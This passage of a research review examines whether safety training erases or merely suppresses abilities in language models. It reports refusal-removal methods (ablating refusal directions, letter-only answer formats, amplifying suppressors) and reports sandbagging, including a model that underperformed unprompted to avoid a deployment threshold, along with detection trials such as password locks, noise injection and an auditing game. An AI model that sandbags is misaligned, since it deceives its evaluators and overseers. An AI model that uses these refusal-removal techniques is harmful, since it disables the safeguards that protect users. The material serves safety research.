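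This limits how far the counting experiments apply to real models. The idea of a wrapper, a small change on top of an ability that survives, fits GPT-2 well, but the finding that deleting 5 to 15 neurons removes the wrapper probably does not carry over. A search for a single inhibitor could fail in GPT-2 even though the ability is suppressed rather than erased.

GPT-2 and the artificial safety models may differ because they were trained to change different behaviors. Refusal is nearly the same output for every unsafe request, so one strong signal is enough. Avoiding toxic language means choosing slightly different words in many kinds of sentences, which probably requires many small adjustments.

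### Six alignment algorithms

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, compared DPO with five other ways to train on preferences, using Llama, Qwen and SmolLM models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. For each model, they trained a linear probe to distinguish preferred replies from rejected ones using the activations at the end of each reply. They also measured answer quality with MT-Bench, a set of conversations that another language model grades.

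| Method | What it learns from | Probe, compared with the starting model | Llama score | Qwen score | SmolLM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | – | 6.33 | 7.35 | 4.84 |
| PPO | A score for each reply | About the same | 6.23 | 7.37 | 4.94 |
| GRPO | Scores relative to other replies to the same prompt | Better | 6.36 | 7.35 | 4.69 |
| KTO | Single replies marked good or bad | Best | 6.31 | 7.28 | 4.70 |
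| SimPO | Pairs of replies, without a frozen copy of the model | About the same | 6.62 | 7.33 | 4.59 |
| DPO | Pairs of replies, with a frozen copy | Worse in Llama and Qwen | 6.45 | 7.39 | 4.70 |
| ORPO | Preferred replies, with a penalty for rejected ones | Worse in Llama and Qwen | 2.12 | 5.41 | 4.70 |

DPO and ORPO both made preferences harder to read, but apparently for different reasons. A crosscoder showed that DPO had rotated many of the features that the two models share, while ORPO had weakened them. After DPO, Llama and Qwen scored slightly higher on benchmarks than before, so the change did them no obvious harm. After ORPO, Llama's score fell by two thirds. Its features may have weakened because the training damaged the model in general, in which case the weakening would be weak evidence of targeted suppression.

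Sinha and colleagues also followed one feature per model family, using an SAE trained on the starting model. In Llama and Qwen, ORPO made the feature much less active. In SmolLM, ORPO left it about as active as before, while GRPO lowered it at one of the two layers they examined. The same algorithm can therefore have different effects in different models. These readings are less reliable than the probe results, partly because a fixed SAE gives a lower reading when a feature rotates as well as when it weakens. The published details also don't quite match, since the dictionary is said to have 4,096 features but the Llama feature is number 15,132.

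The study cannot confirm or refute the wrapper account. The probe measures whether a model distinguishes good replies from bad ones, not whether it could still write the bad ones. The starting models had already been through instruction training, so the comparison covers only one further round. Sinha and colleagues also adjusted only the attention weights, so the MLP changes that Jain, Lubana and colleagues describe could not occur. The study does show that results for DPO in one small model are a poor basis for claims about alignment training in general.

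### From small models to large ones

There is less evidence for larger models. Tests with known abilities stop at 91 million parameters, and the null-space study checks some of its findings in models of up to 8 billion. Still, it is reasonable to expect that fine-tuning can hide an ability in a large model without erasing it. A large network has more dimensions in which to add a signal without disturbing the old ones. Developers also usually fine-tune with learning rates well below those of pretraining, and old abilities survived best under that condition.

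The numbers are unlikely to carry over to language models. Letter counting has exact answers, and each task in the artificial data has its own token, so the tasks hardly compete. Abilities in a language model overlap, so training that suppresses dangerous chemistry may also weaken ordinary chemistry, and training that preserves ordinary chemistry may help the dangerous part survive. The counting experiments also show that enough training at a high enough learning rate can destroy an ability, and some unlearning methods may well reach that point. Small models often kept their old skills, but we can't assume from this that unlearned facts are merely hidden.

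### Silencing French

Another way to know the right answer in advance is to suppress something in a real language model without changing its weights. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (2026) did this with Google's Gemma 3 by ablating an SAE feature specific to French while the model was running. Gemma largely stopped producing French, but it still understood the language, and its results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, were intact.

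The model had not lost its French, because its weights were the same as before, but a tester who only asked it to write French would have concluded that it had. The result also shows that an inactive feature may be weak evidence of what a model has lost. A comparison of activations would show that the French feature had dropped to zero, and the feature's label would suggest a much larger loss than the one that occurred. The feature seems to control whether the model writes in French, while the model's knowledge of French lies elsewhere.

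Ablation during a run is different from fine-tuning, and the researchers leave open whether fine-tuning works the same way. A fairly simple test would be to train a model to stop writing French, then measure separately how well it understands French, translates from it and writes it. For a model that has learned to refuse questions about dangerous chemistry, the equivalent of the comprehension test would be to check whether it can still tell a correct answer from a wrong one.

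## Interventions on refusal: an added switch or a lost ability?

A multiple-choice exam can test whether a model still recognises a correct answer that it refuses to write out. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, ran such a test on the chat models Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They used WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. They asked each question eight or ten times in open form, and also asked it with four options and an instruction to reply with only a letter.

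When instructed to answer with only a letter, the models almost never refused. How often a model refused a question in open form was not significantly related to whether it chose the right letter. Among the questions that Qwen refused in open form, it picked the right letter for 40 and a wrong one for 27, so it was right 60 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The knowledge needed to recognise those answers was therefore still in the model.

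But the result doesn't show that the models could have written good answers to everything they refused. Recognising an answer is easier than producing one, and Epifantsev and colleagues cite earlier research which found that language models can sometimes pick the right option without seeing the question. Refusals were also fairly rare, at about 10 percent of Llama's open replies and 1 percent of Qwen's.

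The options themselves made little difference to whether Llama refused. Epifantsev and colleagues looked at 154 questions that Llama usually refused in open form but answered correctly when asked for a letter. When they showed the options without asking for a letter, the probability that the reply began like a refusal was about 0.5. Adding the letter-only instruction cut it to about 0.05. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because Llama's refusals begin with "I", and a model that follows the instruction can't begin that way.

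The activations give better evidence that refusal hardly started. On questions Llama usually refuses, its layer 11 activations had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction, which is the average difference between refused and answered prompts. With the letter-only instruction, the similarity on the same questions fell below 0.04, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts. A cosine can also fall because the new format adds unrelated content to the activations, so the size of the projection onto the direction would be a safer measure. In Qwen, the difference was weak and based on few questions. At least in Llama, refusal itself seems to be the untriggered ability here, since the open question triggers it but the same content in another format hardly does.

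Epifantsev and colleagues think that the fast choice of a letter suppresses refusal. They tested this by ablating the ten attention heads in Llama that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of a refusal rose from below 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating random heads in the same layers changed little. But the ten heads sit in roughly layers 24 to 31, so they cannot have suppressed the refusal direction at layer 11. Ablating them may have raised refusal only because lowering the probability of the letters leaves more for all other tokens. In Qwen, refusal did not return.

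Deleting the refusal direction was more informative. Llama refused fewer open questions, and its multiple-choice answers hardly changed. We would expect this if the direction encodes the decision to refuse but no knowledge of chemistry.

### One direction, then several

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) made the idea of a refusal direction well known. According to the summary in *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026), erasing one direction prevents refusal, and adding it makes a model refuse even harmless requests. In the score example, this direction would be the inhibitor.

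In larger models, one direction may not be enough. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, deleted one, three or five directions from several Qwen models. The models then received requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts, and a language model judged how often they gave harmful information:

| Model | Unedited | One direction deleted | Three deleted | Five deleted |
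|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 20% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3 4B | 2% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1% | 77% | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

Other ways of finding a single direction also did poorly on the larger models, with success rates between 2 and 23 percent on Qwen3 8B. Deleting up to ten random directions did not change the refusal rates of the 8B and 14B models, so general damage does not explain their results. In the 1.7B model, random deletions raised the rate of harmful answers from 22 to 45 percent, so damage probably explains part of the effect.

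Suppose a model refuses whenever the sum of three signals, with strengths 3, 1 and 1, is above 1. It still refuses if we delete only the strongest signal, which leaves a sum of 2, or only the two weaker ones, which leaves 3. It stops refusing only if we delete the strongest signal and at least one other. Winninger's results look similar, because deleting the later directions while keeping the main one had much less effect than deleting them all.

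This makes a failed ablation hard to interpret. The number of inhibitors is unknown in advance, so a small recovery may only mean that some of them are still active. For example, deleting only the main direction from Qwen3 14B raises harmful answers from 0 to 6 percent, and someone who saw only that result might conclude that safety training had erased the abilities.

Size may not be the only reason the deletions affected the larger models less. One deletion had nearly four times the effect on Qwen2.5 7B as on Qwen3 8B, which is only slightly larger. The Qwen3 models write out long reasoning before they reply and Qwen2.5 does not, so reasoning training may matter too. The result for Qwen3 14B is also uncertain, because its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell after the deletions for reasons that Winninger can't explain. A damaged model may fail to give harmful information only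 because it gives less useful information of any kind.

It is also unclear what the extra directions represent. When Winninger added each direction to Qwen3 8B on harmless requests, the main one caused refusals. The second caused some refusals but soon made the text incoherent, and the others had little or no effect. They may help sustain a refusal that something else has started.

A harmful answer also doesn't have to be correct. Winninger asks, for example, how a judge should grade bomb-making instructions that use soap as the main ingredient. These percentages measure how often a model stopped refusing, which is only indirect evidence about what it knows.

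### Old features on new prompts

If fine-tuning adds refusal, it could do so by creating new concepts or by making old ones fire in new situations. Galichin and colleagues argue that it reuses old ones. They trained SAEs with 65,536 features on base models only, then used them to read the activations of the chat versions. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, they selected the 64 features that fired most strongly on harmful requests relative to harmless ones and combined them to approximate the refusal direction.

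The approximation had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the real direction. Deleting it cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 1.0 to about 0.1, roughly the same as deleting the real direction. Selecting the 64 features by the base model's activity instead gave an approximation with a similarity of 0.34, and deleting that one cut the share only to about 0.7. The two sets shared five features.

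Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning changes when and how strongly existing features fire. On this account, refusal adds new activity but no new concepts. This is compatible with the null-space account, in which safety training adds a signal and leaves the old outputs in place.

The direction could also include concepts that the base model never represented. A cosine of 0.51 means that the 64 features account for $0.51^2$, or 26 percent, of the direction's squared length, so they leave 74 percent unexplained.

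The low similarity also makes the ablation result surprising. If a refusal signal has strength 10 along the real direction, deleting the approximation leaves $10 \times (1 - 0.26) = 7.4$ of it, yet refusal almost disappeared. Perhaps the later layers use only the part of the direction that the old features capture, or perhaps refusal has a threshold above 7.4. If there is a threshold, the features selected from the base model may have done worse only because deleting their combination leaves 8.8. Deleting random directions that also have a cosine of 0.51 with the real one could separate these explanations. If this suppressed refusal equally well, the particular features would matter less than Galichin and colleagues suggest.

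The small overlap between the two sets may also be partly an artefact of where the activations were read. The chat model's activations were read at the last token of its chat format and the base model's at a line break, because the base model has no chat format. Different tokens could activate different features even if the models treated harmful requests alike.

Galichin and colleagues also compared six pairs of base and chat models on ordinary text, looking only at tokens where the two models' activations differed substantially. They divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either, and got ratios from 0.1 to 0.5. Their SAEs keep exactly 100 features per token, so the models shared about 18 to 67 of them. Because the count is fixed, the number of features lost always equals the number gained.

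The refusal study examines only features that fire on harmful requests. The features they displaced from the top 100 could include some that the base model uses to carry out the request, and these matter more for finding what refusal training switched off. Listing the displaced features would require little beyond the activations that Galichin and colleagues already collected, although some would have only weakened and just missed the top 100.

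### Refusal and the detection of injected concepts

Refusal training can apparently also suppress abilities unrelated to harmful requests. Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, studied whether a chat model can report interference with its activations. They added the direction for a concept such as "bread" to Gemma 3 27B's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. They suspected that chat training suppresses such reports by teaching models to deny having thoughts.

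Deleting the refusal direction raised the detection rate from 10.8 to 63.8 percent. The share of trials in which the model both detected the concept and named it correctly rose from 4.6 to 24.1 percent. False positives, where the model reported a concept when nobody had added one, rose from 0 to 7.3 percent.

The false positives suggest that the deletion made Gemma more inclined to answer yes, which might explain the result on its own. In a standard model of yes-or-no judgements, each trial produces a score with normally distributed noise, and the answer is yes if the score passes a threshold. A detection rate of 63.8 percent and a false positive rate of 7.3 percent imply that the average scores with and without an added concept are 1.81 standard deviations apart. With the same separation and a stricter threshold, a detection rate of 10.8 percent would come with about 0.12 percent false positives,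 which an experiment could easily record as zero. The figures are therefore consistent with the threshold falling while the ability to detect concepts stayed the same, as we would expect if refusal had been suppressing the reports.

Base models didn't have this ability. The base version of Gemma reported a concept in about 40 percent of trials whether or not there was one. To find out when the ability appears, Macar and colleagues tested OLMo 3.1 32B, which has public checkpoints from each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, its detection rate was 11.5 percentage points below its false positive rate. After DPO, it was 9.8 points above. In their own DPO run, the gap reached 14.4 points, but it was 0.6 points when they randomly swapped preferred and rejected replies.

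Chat training therefore seems to create the ability and then suppress much of it. A researcher who compared Gemma's base and chat versions would find a modest new ability and could easily miss that refusal was suppressing most of it. Suppression can occur without any loss relative to the base model, and a search that starts from the base model's features can't find those cases.

Macar and colleagues repeated the deletion on four more models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The best improvement in detection rate minus false positive rate ranged from 14.6 points in OLMo to 58.2 in Gemma, though OLMo's average gain was negligible at the strength used for the main Gemma result. Deleting a random direction of matched size gave no improvement in most settings. Deleting only one direction per layer also removed some of these models' refusals, but the threshold for counting this was low, at three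 of ten harmful prompts.

A different intervention had a similar effect. Macar and colleagues fine-tuned the chat models on pairs of replies, training them to prefer the one that affirmed having some kind of internal state over the one that denied it. Detection improved in most models, and false positives stayed near zero. Fine-tuning the models to prefer emotional language caused many false positives. The pairs were about internal states in general, so they probably didn't teach the models how to detect an added concept.

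Even a change of prompt can bring out the ability. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) added a concept to the activations of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B during the first turn of a conversation, removed it, and then asked the model about it. The average probability of a "yes" rose from 0.3 percent to 39.9 percent when the prompt included a document explaining how a model could access its earlier internal states, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. Adding random noise of the same size instead had almost no effect.

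Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to its intermediate layers. The "yes" signal peaked around layer 60 of 64 and dropped sharply in the last few layers. The information was therefore present, and something near the output reduced the signal. This could be an inhibitor or a weakened connection.

Other results make the prompt's effect less clear. Adding a concept also shifted answers to confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. In Llama 3.3 70B, the same document lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent. Because a prompt that reveals an ability in one model may hide it in another, a tester needs to try several prompts.

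### Measuring how strongly a feature is held down

In all these experiments, researchers already had an inhibitor or a prompt to test. Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, propose a score for finding suppressed features more systematically. They call it Counterfactual Activation Potential (CAP). They use transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but predict what an MLP block writes from what it reads. For a feature $f$ and a prompt $P$, they define

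$$\alpha_f(P) = e_f \cdot \bar r(P) \qquad \gamma_f(P) = \sum_s |w_{s \to f}|\, \bar a_s(P)$$

The drive $\alpha_f$ measures how far the average residual stream $\bar r$ points along the direction $e_f$ that activates the feature. The suppression strength $\gamma_f$ adds up the influence of every active feature $s$ that pushes $f$ down, where $w_{s \to f}$ is the strength of that connection and $\bar a_s$ is the average activation of $s$. Criticality is the share of refused prompts with $f$ active that the model answers harmfully when $f$ is ablated by setting it to zero. CAP multiplies criticality by the drive and the suppression strength, with the latter two measured in standard deviations from their averages.

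Swain and Dutta tested 50 candidate features in each of five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Between 78 and 100 percent of the candidates turned at least one refusal into a harmful answer when ablated. Ablating the most critical feature did so in 82.5 percent of cases.

They then used an automated attack to rephrase refused requests until the models complied. In Qwen3 1.7B, suppression of the highest-scoring feature quadrupled and the feature's activation fell by 80 percent. To test whether suppression can cause compliance, they kept the prompts fixed and amplified each feature's suppressors eightfold. This lowered the features' activations by 42 percent on average and turned 29 percent of refusals into compliance. Amplifying random active features instead lowered the activations by 6 percent and changed 5 percent of refusals.

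The criticality figures look hard to reconcile with Winninger's, but the percentages have different denominators. In Qwen3 8B, ablating a single feature turned up to 53.8 percent of refusals into harmful answers, while deleting a whole direction did so for about 20 percent of requests. Swain and Dutta count only refused prompts on which the feature is active. They also took their prompts from WildJailbreak, which includes many attempts to get around refusal, so some of the refusals may have been close to failing already.

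In the reverse test, Swain and Dutta restored one feature to its earlier level on a successful attack prompt, but the model rarely refused again. The assistant persona feature, by contrast, repaired misaligned models by itself. This difference suggests that refusal depends on several features at once, so restoring quiet features one at a time could miss a real loss.

The score example shows a problem with the definition of drive. The suppressed model has a signal of 4 and an inhibitor of 6, but the residual stream already contains what the inhibitor wrote, so the formula gives $\alpha = 4 - 6 = -2$. Swain and Dutta count a feature as suppressed only if its drive is positive, so they could miss one that is completely suppressed. Adding the suppression back gives $\alpha + \gamma = -2 + 6 = 4$, which is closer to what "drive" should mean. This correction extends their method and would need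 testing.

CAP can also give a high score to the wrong feature. If a feature's drive and suppression are both one standard deviation below average, the product is $(-1) \times (-1) = 1$, the same as if both were one above average. Reporting the three quantities separately would avoid this.

Swain and Dutta's method has two further limits for finding what fine-tuning switches off. It studies features that a prompt suppresses in a model whose weights stay the same. Its first filter also keeps only features that fire on at least ten refused prompts, and more on refused prompts than on harmless ones. In Qwen3 8B, fewer than 36,000 of about 5.9 million features fired on any prompt, and the filter started from those. The filter would therefore discard, before measuring suppression, any feature that fine-tuning had silenced everywhere.

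The method could probably be adapted by selecting features that fire in the base model and measuring their drive and suppression in the fine-tuned model on the same prompts. Measuring each feature's criticality would require restoring it, because setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing.

### Does the intervention uncover the behaviour or create it?

Ablation and steering can put a network into a state that no ordinary prompt would produce. The resulting behaviour may come from that unusual state, which would make it poor evidence of what the model could do before the intervention. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is a common risk. For example, if a model's activations always lie within a circle of radius 1, an intervention could combine the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second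 coordinate of (0, 1). The result, (1, 1), lies 1.41 from the centre, so it never occurs naturally even though each of its coordinates does.

Grant and colleagues call such a change harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway that the model doesn't use on ordinary inputs. If deleting the refusal direction activated a hidden pathway, the model would answer again even though nothing had been suppressing the answer.

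In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested this by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. The tasks were simple choices, such as between "he" and "she". When Liu and Chen trained a search procedure to find a direction that controlled the choice of pronoun, it relied on the more easily detectable planted pathways in 81 to 100 percent of its successes. Measuring how far the altered activations lay from ordinary ones did not help identify these cases, because on the pronoun task, successes that used a planted pathway tended to be closer to ordinary activations than genuine successes were.

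They then looked for the same problem in unmodified models. Their check forces later neurons back into the ranges seen in ordinary runs with the same output, then measures how much of the effect disappears. Standard interventions, including ones that use average differences, depended on out-of-range activity in at most 0.8 percent of their successes. But when they barred the search from using the most obvious directions in Qwen2.5 7B, about 30 percent of its successes on a grammar task depended on out-of-range activity.

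This is fairly reassuring about refusal directions computed as a simple difference in averages, but less so about directions optimised to produce an effect. For Gemma, Macar and colleagues optimised the strength of the deletion layer by layer until the model gave harmful but coherent answers. They used a simpler procedure in their cross-model comparison, so this objection applies less to those results, though most of the gains were smaller.

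In tests with planted pathways, the check also missed nearly all the false successes in which each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual. It caught at most 2.6 percent of these, compared with 80 to 94 percent of those that pushed individual neurons out of range. Macar and colleagues acknowledge a related possibility in their own results, that deleting the refusal direction "may open alternative evidence channels" that the original model did not use.

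Tests with random directions show that the effect doesn't come from damage in general, but a hidden pathway could still respond to the refusal direction in particular. The content of the recovered behaviour is better evidence. A hidden pathway might turn a "no" into a "yes", but it is hard to see how it could supply the right name for an added concept, or the correct answer to a chemistry question, unless that information was already in the model. By this standard, the harmful answers in Winninger's study are weak evidence of intact knowledge, because the judge did not systematically check the facts.

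The evidence is stronger when nobody alters the activations. Epifantsev and colleagues recovered correct answers by changing only the requested format, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues improved detection with a document in the prompt. A prompt can change what a model computes, but it can't add knowledge that the prompt doesn't contain. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, treats the idea that safety training changes outputs without fully changing representations as a hypothesis about particular models and interventions. That caution is reasonable for the deletion experiments, most of which used models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. It applies less to the narrower claim that a refusal can coexist with the knowledge needed to answer.

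Applying Liu and Chen's check to refusal would be a direct test. The check requires ordinary runs in which the model answers, so it wouldn't work on a model that always refuses. But Llama refused some WMDP questions in only one to five of ten attempts, so researchers could use its other attempts to measure the normal range of each later neuron's activity when it answers. If deleting the refusal direction still produced answers with the later neurons held within those ranges, a hidden pathway would be a much less likely explanation.

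## Detection trials on models trained to hide an ability

Liu and Chen could measure how well their check worked because they had planted the hidden pathways themselves. For the same reason, other researchers train a model to hide an ability, then test whether a detection method finds it.

Most of these trials concern sandbagging, which means underperforming on purpose, usually on a test of dangerous abilities. A developer might train a model to do this to avoid regulation, and some researchers worry that future models will do it without being trained to. It is hard to establish that a neural network is underperforming on purpose, so most of the trials use a simpler stand-in, the password-locked model, which performs well only when its prompt contains a password.

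Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) introduced password-locked models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They fine-tuned a model to imitate a strong model on prompts with a password and a much weaker one on prompts without it. Researchers can use the password to see what the model can do, then check whether a detection method reveals the same ability without it.

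A convenient measure of success is the recovered share of the gap:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{recovered} - \text{locked}}{\text{unlocked} - \text{locked}}$$

If a model scores 30 percent without the password, 80 percent with it and 68 percent after some intervention, the intervention has recovered (68 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 76 percent of the gap. This share is unreliable when the gap is small. With scores of 86 and 90 on a test of 100 questions, one more right answer after the intervention raises the share by 25 percentage points. The share exceeds 100 percent if the intervention raises the score above the score with the password.

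### What a few demonstrations recovered

Greenblatt and colleagues trained models with about 7 billion parameters to hide their ability at coding, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining bugs in code unless the prompt contained a password. They then fine-tuned these locked models on correct answers to prompts without the password. On tasks with long answers, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred, perhaps because a single letter carries much less information than a worked solution. Demonstrations from one subject usually unlocked the others, even when each subject had its own password.

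Recovery sometimes fell short because of the demonstrations used for training. On bug explanations, training on reference answers left the model well below its performance with the password, while training on the strong model's answers brought it very close to that level. A tester who had only the reference answers would have underestimated the model's ability. Training on demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, raised the locked models above Llama 7B's own level but often left them far below what they could do.

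Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to check answers but no demonstrations. It worked when the locked model was sometimes right. In mathematics, the locked model imitated a model that rarely solved the problems, so there were few right answers to reward.

A lock added by fine-tuning may be unusually shallow. To test this, researchers trained tiny transformers on a symbol-manipulation task with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many demonstrations as unlocking models locked later by fine-tuning, though the number was still small.

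### Why random damage can raise a score

Unlike demonstrations, noise injection doesn't require someone who knows the right answers, because it only adds random numbers to the model's weights. This should make an ordinary model perform worse. In a sandbagging model, it may damage whatever suppresses the ability and leave the ability itself mostly intact.

Suppose a random change breaks the lock with probability 0.2 and, independently, the skill with probability 0.2. A single change then has a 16 percent chance of breaking only the lock, and there is a 58 percent chance that at least one of five independent changes does so. If the model has no lock, none of these changes should improve its performance.

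Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tested noise injection on models from several families. They tried about 100 noise strengths with five random draws and divided the best accuracy by the accuracy without noise. This ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14 in models that were not made to underperform, and between 1.18 and 10.3 in models that were prompted to underperform or password-locked.

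The largest ratios can overstate how much of the skill the noise restored. The ratio of 10.3 came from a multiple-choice test of school science. Accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, so the model must have started below 10 percent, whereas guessing among four options gives 25 percent. If the noise only turned deliberate wrong answers into guesses, it would raise a score of 5 percent to 25 percent, a ratio of 5, without restoring any of the skill.

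A score that far below chance is already a sign of hidden knowledge, because a model has to identify the right answer to avoid it so reliably. Psychologists use this principle to detect people who feign memory problems. But looking for below-chance scores misses models that underperform in other ways. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) reports that small models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. A model that always picks option C scores about 25 percent, which is chance level, regardless of what it knows.

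Mathematics word problems provide better evidence because they are hard to solve by guessing. Tice and colleagues gave Mistral Large, which has about 120 billion parameters, 30 such problems and a note saying it would not be deployed if it performed too well. It was not told to underperform, yet it solved only two thirds of the problems. Two versions with added noise solved all 30. In its written reasoning, the original model mentioned the threshold and announced a wrong answer, while the noisy versions never commented on the note. The noise may have worked simply by making the model ignore the note.

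### The auditing game

In these experiments the researchers knew which models were sandbagging. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published a trial in which the detecting team did not know this. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team made the models, and a blue team had to say which ones were sandbagging and on which tests. Each team had three or four people, and a referee enforced the rules.

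The red team made five models for a trial game and five for the final. It built the four sandbagging models on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and the six benign ones on other models. A sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test with its password than without it. A benign model could score no more than 5 points below the model it came from. The blue team could also examine a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, that it knew to be benign.

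The blue team did fairly well in the trial game. It caught one of the two sandbagging models, had moderate suspicions about the other and raised no false alarms. For the final, the red team trained odd but harmless habits into some of the models, such as double negatives and sudden changes of language. The blue team worked for 160 person-hours without training the models, then for another 80 in which it could train them. Its final estimates of the probability that each model was sandbagging were:

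| Model | What it was | Before training access | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging only on a computer-security test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, with double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, with changes of language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a padded copy of the small trusted model | 95% | 95% |

Of the five models, the blue team classified one correctly before it was allowed to train them and two afterwards. Calling all five benign would have got three right. The early success, on Oak, was partly luck, because the team's strongest suspicion concerned a reasoning test on which Oak was not sandbagging. The rules required a probability of at least 90 percent for every sandbagging model, so the team probably exaggerated its estimates somewhat.

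Reading the models' answers produced many false alarms. An automated reader flagged Baobab's score of 49.9 percent on a science test as suspicious because it was so close to half. Yew computed exactly what the trusted model did, but the team distrusted it because it repeated commands that had already failed, and they expected a larger model to do better. Cedar's wrong answers looked like a weak model's ordinary mistakes, and the team found nothing odd in them.

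Changing the prompt didn't separate the two groups either. Many prompts, including some unrelated to the task, raised the scores of benign models, and Cedar gained less from new prompts than Yew did. Prompt-based recovery in general calls for caution, because a higher score with a new prompt may only mean that the earlier prompt was poor.

Linear probes for deception did better. The team trained them on activations from models instructed to play an honest or a dishonest character. The probes gave Cedar high scores on many tests, and the scores fell when the researchers later supplied the password. But double negatives also triggered the probes in Baobab, and in Oak the probes didn't distinguish sandbagging from honest effort. The blue team didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them, which was a mistake in Cedar's case.

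The best method was to train a model repeatedly on a single correct answer from a stronger model, then rerun the whole test. This raised Cedar's score to at least the level it reached with the password on every test where it was sandbagging. The team ran out of time to do the same for Oak on the security test, but when the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by 35 percentage points.

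Training on a good answer probably did best because it works directly on the output and doesn't require anyone to find the lock. One example also contains too little information to teach a broad skill, so a large gain across a whole test suggests that the model already had the skill. The method was worse at telling sandbagging from ordinary underperformance. Baobab gained 10 points on the science test, and so did the trusted model on part of a reasoning test. Oak's password raised its score by only 13 points, so the 35-point gain from training is a recovered share of about 270 percent. Most of that gain must have come from something other than undoing the lock. In tic-tac-toe, nearly every model could score perfectly by copying the demonstrated moves, because the opponent always played the same way.

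The training example also has to come from the right task. Training Cedar on one science answer raised its security test score by 17 points, but training Oak on other tasks left its security score unchanged. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests recovered none of the hidden abilities and lowered most scores. Refusal and these locks therefore seem to be separate mechanisms, so removing refusal does not test for a lock.

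Taylor and colleagues tried several more techniques after they knew the answers. Noise raised the best score by 9 percent on average where a model was sandbagging and by 4 percent where it wasn't, a difference too small and irregular to rely on. They also examined Cedar and Oak with SAEs built for the original Llama, mainly by looking at the features that fired most. Some of these features concerned hedging, errors and refusal, but the top feature in the original model on the same tests was also about refusal. The blue team would have needed the original model to look for features that the lock had silenced, and a real auditor may not have it either.

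The game included too few models (ten) and blue teams (one) to estimate any method's error rate. It does show that some methods can fail badly under realistic conditions. The successes found after the game are weaker evidence, because it is much easier to interpret an ambiguous feature in a model already known to be sandbagging.

### Setting one coordinate

Fine-tuning may teach a model a new ability instead of recovering a hidden one, so researchers have looked for a way to recover hidden abilities while the model runs. Steering seemed not to work, since *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij et al., 2025) found that it failed to recover them. In the same study, prompting worked on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on code.

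In August 2026, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, revised that conclusion. They collect activations for about 40 questions, once when the model answers honestly and once when it sandbags. The difference between the two averages gives a direction $v$ of length 1 at each layer. They then replace the activation's position along that direction with its average honest value $t^*$:

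$$h \mapsto h - (h \cdot v)\,v + t^* v$$

Grafting, unlike ordinary steering, removes the old value first, so the result is always $t^*$. An automated search chooses up to five layers where grafting brings the model's output closest to its honest output.

Le and colleagues tested eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on school science questions. Grafting recovered 94 to 101 percent of the performance gap, about as much as fine-tuning. Noise recovered at most 3 percent. In the two models where they tried fewer pairs of examples, two to five pairs were enough to find the direction.

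Deleting a direction can fail because it doesn't move the activation far enough. In their measurements on a small Qwen model, the activation's position along the direction was −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. As they moved the position from −28 to +68, accuracy stayed low until roughly +31, about 61 percent of the way along, and then rose sharply. Deletion sets the position to 0, and it recovered only 34 percent of the gap on average. In the 32-billion-parameter model, it recovered 6 percent. As in Winninger's refusal experiments, a failed deletion doesn't show that the ability is gone.

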